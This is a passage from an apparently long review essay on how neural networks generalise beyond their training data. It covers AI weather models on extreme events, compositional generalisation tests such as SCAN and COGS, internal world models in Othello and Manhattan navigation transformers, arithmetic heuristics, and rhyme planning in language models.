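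StormGen had an easier task in one respect, because the researchers instructed it to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme. They also defined "extreme" by the combination of duration and intensity. The training data may have included some storms that lasted as long and others that were as intense, so some of StormGen's success could come from combining properties of different training storms.

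Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that three AI weather models underestimated how often temperature records fell and by how much. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) challenge the broader claim that such models can't go beyond the historical record. They object that the models output a single forecast, trained to approximate the average of the possible outcomes. If a town's record is 40°C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 37°C or 43°C, that average is 40°C. When the record falls, this forecast will be three degrees too low, even if the model understands the weather perfectly.

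Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on heat, cold and wind records set in 2022. The AI ensembles scored better on heat and cold records in almost every comparison. As records were broken by wider margins, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also reports an advantage for AI models. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for two AI ensembles. Statistically correcting the physics ensemble lowered its share to between 9% and 16%, so the gap on this measure comes mostly from a fault in the uncorrected ensemble. The AI models still scored better than the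 corrected ensemble on measures that also penalise false alarms.

These results are compatible with FourCastNet's failure because the records are local. A temperature that is unprecedented in one town may be common elsewhere, so the training data may include similar weather from other places, much as a network could learn about Pacific storms from storms in other oceans. Neither study retrained a model without the hottest weather. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 papers in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage on record-breaking events. Their formal review excluded preprints and found little evidence on ensembles.

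Cyclone intensity remains a weakness even for ensembles. Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN on storms from 2025 and found that it predicted their locations better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, but its peak winds were too weak. Stronger winds still went with lower pressure in its forecasts almost as consistently as in the reference data (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.88, respectively). This is a looser test than gradient-wind balance, but it shows that a model can get the strength of storms wrong and still reproduce how their properties vary together.

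Some of the missing intensity may be easy to restore. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) report in *AIFS-TC* that a simple correction to another AI model's output made its intensity forecasts competitive with the best operational ones. This suggests the uncorrected forecasts contained useful information about intensity, though a correction that works on known storms may not work on stronger ones.

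### What a search would have to work with

In weather forecasting, a search could look through many possible futures for an extreme one, rather than for a best move. Sun and colleagues' experiment indicates that this would not have helped the networks trained without strong storms. They ran 5,100 forecasts from each of two stages in the storms' growth, and none reached the lowest pressures observed. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulated atmosphere was becoming unstable and about to break down. None of the forecasts contained a realistic Category 5 storm, so no search could have selected one.

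Search can find new extremes if the model can produce them. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) used NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with equations of atmospheric motion. Repeatedly adjusting the starting conditions produced a heatwave 3.7°C hotter than any in a set of 75 ordinary runs. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona and obtained a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

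The model still limits what such a search can find. *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (2026) uses a target of 975 hPa instead of the pressures typical of major hurricanes, because its model produced too few storms of Category 3 or above.

Evaluating candidate structures is another obstacle for proteins. Co-folding models can assign high confidence to impossible structures, so generating more candidates and keeping the one with the highest confidence could preserve the error, as deeper search did when KataGo misjudged a ring of stones. The simulations by Masters and colleagues reached a different answer because they used physical forces to evaluate structures.

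But a search with a physical score isn't always more accurate. Masters and colleagues cite a benchmark on which AutoDock Vina, a conventional docking program, placed about 60% of ligands correctly when given the binding site, while AlphaFold 3 placed over 93%. A model that relies on learned patterns can be more accurate than an approximate physical score on complexes like those in its training data and still fail when someone alters the binding pocket.

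The proposed remedies mostly change the model or add physics to the search. In the University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, Lill recommends building physical and chemical laws into future co-folding models. Sun and colleagues suggest searching for rare storms with a physics-based model, using quick AI forecasts only to pick out the runs heading towards one, then concentrating computation on those runs. The storms that model generates could become training data for the AI model.

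## Tests of compositional generalisation: new combinations of known parts

In a test of compositional generalisation, every part of a test example occurs in the training data and only the combination is new, as when a chess network has to find legal moves on a board with a third queen. This is less demanding than the test FourCastNet failed, which was to forecast strong tropical cyclones after training on data that contained none. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set the challenge behind compositional tests in 1988. They argued that neural networks learn associations and so can't capture the systematic way in which people combine what they know. For example, someone who understands "run", "jump" and "run twice" also understands "jump twice".

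### Learning "jump" but not "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this challenge into a task called SCAN. A network reads a command in simplified English and outputs a sequence of actions. A small grammar of 13 words generates all 20,910 commands, and each has exactly one correct output:

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| walk twice | WALK WALK |
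| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

Lake and Baroni trained 180 recurrent networks of different sizes and designs, and withheld different commands in each experiment. In the hardest one, "jump" appeared in training only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of command.

| Commands withheld from training | Best network overall | Best network on this test |
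|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 or more actions | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| All longer commands with "turn left" | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| All longer commands with "jump" | 0.08% | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was easier because its action also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", so it appeared in many training sequences. The JUMP action appeared in training only with the one-word command "jump".

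Even the successful networks made strange errors. One correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" as RTURN JUMP LTURN LTURN but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left", which should be RTURN JUMP LTURN. In a typical run of the "jump" experiment, the network got only two of the withheld commands right, and both began with a plain "jump" followed by a familiar command, as in "jump and run opposite right".

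Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal states for different commands using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The state for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The state closest to "jump" was the one for "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, which may explain why it did not apply what it had learned about "walk twice" to "jump twice".

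Lake and Baroni also checked whether the networks gave the correct output a higher probability but missed it by choosing actions one at a time. For almost every error, the network gave its wrong output a higher probability than the correct one, so a search for the most probable output would also have failed.

### Early results on longer and more complex problems

Later benchmarks used richer language. In COGS, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) cites transformer scores of 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on new combinations. In CFQ, the output is a database query. Its designers kept the individual parts similar between the training and test sets and measured how far the combinations differed. Transformers did well on CFQ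 when the combinations were similar, but their accuracy dropped sharply on new structures, according to *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025).

Changing the network helped only partly. Convolutional networks did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, so they had not fully learned any of the rules. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which fine-tuning larger language models on such tasks generally did not improve results or made them worse.

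*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to arithmetic, logic puzzles and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. Without further training, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included every intermediate step. These models are now several generations old, but the paper's explanations for the results still matter.

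One explanation is that errors compound. If each step is correct with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the answer, the chance of getting $n$ steps right is $p^n$. With 99% accuracy per step and 100 steps, this gives

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Raising the accuracy per step to 99.9% would give an overall accuracy of about 90%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. A model could therefore have learned every rule and still fail at most long problems.

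But compounding alone predicts a gradual decline. At 99% per step, going from 100 steps to 150 lowers the success rate only from 37% to 22%. GPT-3's sudden failure just outside its training range suggests that the steps had become less accurate. Dziri and colleagues' other explanation is that the models match fragments of a problem to fragments seen in training. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn to get that digit right without learning to multiply. The models did learn such patterns, and they often got parts of an answer right even when the whole was wrong.

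### When several rules fit the data

A training set in which "jump" always appears alone is consistent with at least two rules. "Jump" might be a verb like "walk", or it might be a complete command that never combines with anything. A network that learns the second rule still fits its training data. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) makes this objection, arguing that the networks failed because they memorised biases that really exist in the SCAN training set.

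Lake and Baroni partly anticipated this objection by adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training data and testing the network on the rest. Accuracy was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Eight examples are enough to refute the rule that "jump" always stands alone, so this ambiguity can't explain the whole failure. But narrower rules still fit the data, such as one that lets "jump" combine only with words it appeared with in training.

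Geiger and colleagues (2019) raised a stricter version of the objection. By their standard, a training set is fair if a simple learner that memorises how each operation treats each kind of input could solve the test. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo point out in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) that some COGS tests fail this standard. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur in training only as the object of a sentence, but the network must then interpret "The pizza in the oven burned", where such a phrase is the subject.

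Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict, because people easily understand a long subject even when they have never met its structure in that position. Matching people is a reasonable goal, but people have heard a much wider range of sentences than COGS contains. A network trained on a narrow range may fail because it has seen too few kinds of sentence, even if it is able to combine parts.

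High scores can also be misleading. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. The actions in SCAN's outputs depend little on one another, so simple models can do well without composing much.

### More kinds of phrase, not just more sentences

Moisio and colleagues tested whether a wider range of evidence would help. They trained small transformers on COGS and kept the test with phrases like "the pizza in the oven" as subjects. No training set contained such a subject. Instead, they added other kinds of noun phrase step by step, each row of the table including the additions above it:

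| Added to the training data | Accuracy on the withheld combination |
|---|---|
| Only more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| "A dog eating a bone", as subject | 6.2% |
| The same structure, as object too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented noun-phrase structures | 92.4% |

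The amount of data doesn't explain the rise, because the training set in the first row had as many words as the largest of the others. The improvement came from type diversity, the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given type. If many structures appear as both subject and object, the network is more likely to treat noun phrases as interchangeable. Adding verb tenses doesn't increase the variety of noun phrases, and the small gain from it was well within the variation between training runs. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 18 percentage points, so the individual steps are less certain than the overall rise.

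The same held for SCAN, for which Moisio and colleagues made 120 training sets of nearly equal size. The transformers carried out at most about 3% of the withheld "jump" commands without added verbs, and up to 93% when the training data included 90 invented verbs that combined in the same way as "walk". Withheld sentence structures also became easier when the training data contained more structures of their type. But other kinds of variety could lower accuracy. Adding 90 new verb-phrase structures to training data that already had the 90 invented verbs lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, because each verb then appeared in fewer examples.

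These results also complicate CFQ's measure of difficulty, which is how much the combinations in the training and test sets differ. In the SCAN variants, adding variety to the training data increased this difference, yet accuracy rose. In CFQ, the difference came mostly from making the test less familiar.

On SLOG, a harder relative of COGS, the changes raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%, and part of that gain came from a different format for the formulas rather than from more diverse data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found a similar benefit from diversity in vision. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, models learned to recognise new combinations when their training data were more diverse, but more data alone was not enough.

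### Practice at combining, and coverage of the parts

In 2017, Lake and Baroni suggested training a network on many small environments governed by similar rules, so that it would learn to look for rules. They published a version of this in 2023, called meta-learning for compositionality. The network practises on a long series of small invented grammars. It receives a few examples from each grammar and must interpret new combinations, so memorising word meanings from earlier grammars doesn't help. An and Du cite the result as showing that networks can reach human-like systematicity when training optimises specifically for it. The result answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about what networks can do, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training on one domain produces the same skill.

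Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, applied ordinary training at a larger scale to plain feedforward networks, which pass their input once through a few layers. Each task was to imitate a small target network, made by adding several weight matrices from a fixed set of modules. The trained network received a description of the chosen modules along with an input and had to produce the target network's output. Choosing three modules out of 16 gives 560 combinations, and choosing six out of 32 gives more than 900,000.

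The researchers withheld most combinations from training, up to 99.9% in some experiments. With enough training tasks and a large enough network, the networks performed almost perfectly on the withheld tasks. When tasks combined three of 16 modules, the networks accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs, depending on how the researchers described the task. The number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. The researchers found the same pattern when the networks had to act well in a grid world with combined rewards, which is closer to a game-playing policy.

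Generalising to new combinations required training data that included every module and did not divide the modules into groups that never mixed. If modules 1 to 8 combine only with each other, and likewise modules 9 to 16, the training data contain no examples of the two groups interacting, and adding more examples of the same kind won't change that.

### New sequences that do something familiar

A new combination of parts can still produce a familiar result. For example, sorting a list and then removing its consonants gives the same output as removing the consonants and then sorting. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that such overlaps can make networks look better at composition than they are.

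Researchers trained small transformers to apply sequences of two to six functions to strings of letters and tested them on withheld sequences. Direct models output only the final result, while step-by-step models also wrote each intermediate result. One set of functions was six random lookup tables, each replacing every letter with another. Almost every sequence of these tables has a different overall effect. On withheld sequences of the same length, the direct models scored 0% and the step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

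Lack of information doesn't explain the 0%. A lookup table of this kind is reversible, so the training data can determine the effect of a sequence that is missing from them. If $f_i$ stands for table $i$, the result of applying table 1 and then table 2 follows from three other pairs:

$$f_2 \circ f_1 = (f_2 \circ f_3) \circ (f_4 \circ f_3)^{-1} \circ (f_4 \circ f_1)$$

A learner that assumed two tables in succession could use this relation. The direct models apparently did not find it.

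The other set of functions included sorting, keeping only the vowels and finding the most common letter, so different sequences often had the same effect. The direct models almost always failed when no withheld sequence had the same effect as a training sequence. When every withheld sequence did, accuracy rose to 70% according to one table, or roughly 80% according to the text. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test should count a sequence as new only if its overall effect is new.

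Redhardt and colleagues' networks also answered directly, yet they succeeded on tasks with new effects. A likely reason is that their modules are added together and act at once, while Pruthi and colleagues' functions act in sequence and the direct models are not given the intermediate results.

A function's position in the sequence also mattered. For example, a network may fail when a function comes first in the test if it never came first in training. Accuracy fell steadily as the positions of functions in training and test differed more. This also affected step-by-step models, which did well on sequences of new lengths only when those lengths were close to the training length.

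Models can sometimes learn even when intermediate results are hidden. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) reports on transformers that learned to predict the state of a simple world after actions. If one action undoes another, the result of the second can be inferred from the result of the first, even if that transition is missing from the training data. Training on pairs of actions, with the state between them hidden, let the transformers infer at least 93% of such missing transitions, while training on single actions did not. But the transformers never learned rules such as "repeating this action three times returns to the start", even from sequences of up to eight actions.

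Larger pre-trained models show similar limits. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Fine-tuning substantially improved its accuracy on new programs that did the same jobs as those in the training data, but barely changed its accuracy on programs that did other jobs. Schmidt and colleagues gave language models examples that covered the parts of a question, then tested them on questions that combined several facts, such as who is both a parent of Malia Obama and married to Marian Shields Robinson's child. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and then to 0.09 as the questions became more complex than the examples. Even when the prompt contained all the necessary parts, the models scored at most 0.57 on the easiest set. The models had to answer with database queries, so some errors may reflect trouble with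 the query language.

### Traces of composition inside the networks

In Redhardt and colleagues' successful networks, a simple linear probe could identify from the activations which modules a task combined. This held even when the network received only examples of the task's inputs and outputs, although the same kind of probe could not identify the modules directly from those examples. The networks had apparently learned to separate tasks into their modules without needing this separation built into their design.

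An and Du tried to predict success from such internal structure. They trained small transformers on a simplified version of SCAN, withholding commands with 5 to 12 verbs, and measured how well the internal states for "jump" and "twice" predicted the state for "jump twice". Inserting more nonsense words into the training commands made this prediction worse and lowered accuracy on the withheld commands. The prediction error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Training the networks to reduce the error also improved accuracy slightly.

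This is weak evidence that the measure captures composition. Accuracy varied only between about 42% and 47%, and An and Du defined the state for "jump twice" as the average of the states for its two words. An average is easy to predict from its parts, whether or not the network uses either part correctly.

### Composition without comparing alternatives

None of these networks had a separate program for generating and comparing possible answers. Redhardt and colleagues' result is the most direct evidence that such a program isn't needed, because their networks handled new combinations in one pass through a few layers. The training data predicted whether a network succeeded. Each part has to appear in varied positions and with varied partners, and the data has to include enough other parts of the same kind for the network to learn what they have in common.

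Search would help little in most of these tasks. A SCAN command has one correct translation, found by applying the rule for each word, so there are no rival plans to evaluate. In chess or Sokoban, several sequences of familiar moves can look promising, and the hard part is telling which one works. Success on compositional tests therefore doesn't show that a system can master those games without search.

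The step-by-step models show that a network may need more computation without needing search. They generated a single chain of intermediate results, without comparing it with alternatives, and solved sequences on which the direct models scored zero.

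## What models trained on sequences represent: boards, maps, orbits and future words

The step-by-step models of Pruthi and colleagues wrote out their intermediate results, so anyone could check them. A model that only predicts the next item in a sequence may compute intermediate results in its activations. For example, a model trained on lists of game moves could keep track of the board and use it to work out which moves are legal. But it could also predict moves from regularities in the lists, without representing the board.

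### Reading and editing a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues studied this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) using Othello, a game played on an 8 × 8 board. Players place discs to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change several squares, so a list of the squares played doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

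Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of square names, such as C5 or E3, with no rules or picture of the board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that open with C5, one of four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

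Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. A small nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified more than 20%. This left some doubt about how much of the board state the network represented, because a nonlinear probe may compute part of it itself.

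*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler code, in which the model records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", but only 75% when the labels used colours.

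A probe can't show whether the model uses what it encodes, so both teams also changed single discs in the model's internal board to see whether its predictions changed to match. They took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. For example, if nine of the top ten predictions are among the ten legal moves, the count is two.

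| Edit to the internal board | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, giving a board that can occur in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, giving a board that cannot occur (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding one vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding one vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

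The boards that no legal game can reach are especially informative, because the model can't have learned the right moves for them from its training games.

The internal board doesn't account for everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the internal board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model probably uses more than one mechanism.

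Othello-GPT predicts legal moves and has no goal, so the theorem that general agents contain world models doesn't apply to it. The edits to its activations are direct evidence of a world model, so we don't have to infer one from its behaviour.

### Two tests of a street map

A high share of legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

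Two proposed measures look further ahead than the next move. Sequence compression compares two sequences that lead to the same state. A model that tracks the state should accept the same continuations after both, because the same ones are legal. Sequence distinction compares sequences that lead to different states, and tests whether the model recognises continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other.

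Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated the turns in between, using the shortest path, the shortest path after slightly changing the street lengths, or a random walk. The transformers received the start and end points and learned to predict each turn as a compass direction.

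To test how well the models coped with detours, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one. A perfect map would score 100% or 1.00 on every row:

| Test | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (share of distinguishing continuations found) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
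| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

Without detours, 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the true shortest path, even between pairs of places that were not in its training data, but the model navigated poorly when it was forced off its route. The model trained on slightly altered street lengths did about as badly on both measures.

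The random-walk model did much better, but Vafa and colleagues concluded that its map was incoherent too. They reconstructed a street map from its routes and found streets running in physically impossible directions and crossing over others. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes to which they had added random mistakes at the model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, which suggested that the model's errors were not just random mistakes.

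Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games did well on both measures, while one trained on championship games did poorly and failed immediately when it faced detours. Expert games and shortest paths visit few of the states that a detour can lead to, which probably explains why models trained on random sequences learned more about the structure of each domain.

### The map inside the random-walk model

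Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, replied by examining the random-walk model's activations. They could read the taxi's current intersection from them with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then changed the represented position from one intersection next to the destination to another that required a different turn to get there. In 200 test cases, the model chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers inserted random intersections.

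The model also represents the direction to the destination. After this signal was deleted, the model still made legal turns but could seldom reach distant destinations. Its ability to make legal turns is therefore separate from its ability to head toward a destination.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to how the model stores positions. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a small part of the activations. When the pattern for the true position weakens, a pattern for another intersection can take over, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's true position. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination, and such rides were very rare in training. Vafa and colleagues had reconstructed their map from destinations a median of 32 moves away, while training destinations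 were typically nine moves away.

When Beckmann and colleagues repeatedly strengthened the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement supports their explanation, though the compression score remained well below 1. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, including the 94 that failed, the model had placed both routes at the correct intersection. Compression can therefore be low because the model makes mistakes later in a continuation, even when it has placed both routes at the same intersection.

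This defence covers only the random-walk model. In the other two models, only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections passed the same reading test, which fits their collapse under detours. Vafa and colleagues' probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time in those models, but that figure is an average over moments in rides, so busy intersections may account for most of it. Beckmann and colleagues counted each intersection once and used a different kind of probe.

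### Orbits without Newton's law

A model may represent a domain well enough for its training task without using that knowledge in a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 109-million-parameter transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The model predicted the next coordinates from the earlier ones almost perfectly, even for new solar systems.

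The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and on the distance $r$ between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the model had learned something equivalent to this law, it should need few examples to predict forces. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula matching a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including these two:

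$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

A comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison is not quite even, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which only the comparison model received directly. The coordinates reveal little about that mass, since it cancels out of the planet's own acceleration and the simulation left out the pull between planets. Missing masses can't explain the whole failure, because the force should still fall with the square of the distance, and three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. A formula fitted to poor predictions may also be largely arbitrary. The result is therefore good evidence that the model did not apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it applied five other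 laws instead.

The same study tested whether Othello models use the board when they learn something new. The researchers gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the models on a few examples and examined how they labelled other games. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to different games that reach the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. Othello training also made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart, lowering its score from 0.84 to 0.62.

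One reason may be that the models tend to group boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, its boards often had some squares wrong but exactly the right legal moves. This is compatible with the editing experiments, which tested how a model predicts legal moves, not what it relies on when it learns another task.

Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the random-walk taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. A model can therefore have such grouping and still have a detailed map. The grouping even makes the model more reliable, because when the model represents the wrong intersection, a turn that is legal there is often legal at the real one.

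### Many local rules in place of one algorithm

These failures fit a broader account in which a model learns many narrow rules that each work for some inputs, instead of one algorithm that works for all. The most detailed evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama 3 8B, answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced parts of a model's activations with those from a different problem to find which parts affected the answer.

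In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the model's arithmetic performance. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of certain answers when the problem fits a pattern. For example, one responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. In a simplified case of how such rules can combine, one rule boosts results from 150 to 180 and another boosts numbers ending in 8, so 158, 168 and 178 get both boosts. A third rule for results between 140 and 165 would put 158 ahead. The model would get the right answer without borrowing a ten or subtracting one column at a time.

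The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. The model's accuracy was 95% before they disabled any neurons. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and usually by less on other problems. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

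Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories of rules themselves, so they may have imposed human patterns on the neurons. They also note that the models read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes digit-by-digit methods harder to learn. Models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

A model that relies on local rules can still have an internal board or map. The rules describe how the model computes a result, and the editing experiments show that it uses that result. Nikankin and colleagues point to another analysis that found many heuristics in Othello-GPT, and accept that heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves reliably on a board. Arithmetic is different because no such heuristic is likely to work for numbers of every size.

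*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) later defended a stronger interpretation, taking training on Othello games as support for the view that language models internalise the rules of a system instead of memorising patterns. Beckmann and colleagues found that, in one training run, the taxi model learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. It apparently first grouped intersections that allow the same turns and then learned to tell apart those within each group. A model that seems to have only local rules may therefore be at an early stage of learning a map, although a single run can't show how common this is.

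### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

As well as the present state of a board or map, a model can also represent something it has yet to produce. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes one example, in which the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activations representing the word "rabbit", called a feature, influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

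The main evidence is an intervention in which Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the planned word and inserted those for another. The model then ended the line differently and changed the earlier words to fit the new ending. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), this worked only when they made the change at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that selected its rhyme at the last moment would not have responded this way, so the model must have selected an ending several words in advance.

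Hanna and Ameisen used the finding to define planning by two conditions. The model must represent a later word, and that representation must cause it both to write the word and to prepare a suitable context for it. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it has not planned by this definition.

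One study tested five sizes of the open model Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The largest model usually chose "an" correctly because it already represented the coming word, "accountant". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them when a model had failed made "an" more likely. The two smallest models always chose "a".

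Couplets were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it led to it no better than the original words did. The models had mostly selected a rhyme sound in advance without adjusting the rest of the line to fit, although some features in the largest models did set up short phrases, such as "in the night".

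*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break after a poem's first line, especially in the larger models. To check whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions, though that figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line as they wrote the second.

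Large language models therefore don't all plan a whole line around its last word. Size alone doesn't predict which ones do, since Llama 3.1 70B showed no sign of using the line break. Negative results from smaller models are also limited because, as *Planning or Improvisation?* points out, a search for features that write a rhyme word can only reveal plans that take this form.

Lindsey and colleagues' finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan, but the plan may contain only one word. These experiments don't show that the model has already worked out the rest of the line.

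The experiments also give no evidence of search, because the model could have chosen "rabbit" without comparing it with other words. The sound of "grab it" and the mention of a carrot could activate the word directly, much as "Texas" activates "Austin". Neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions requires a model to consider alternatives. Even features for several rhyming words at the line break would not establish search, since they might only reflect how strongly the model associates each word with the first line. Showing search would require evidence that the model estimates how good a line each ending would give, and that changing one of those estimates changes its choice.

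## Looking inside chess networks: look-ahead and what overrides it

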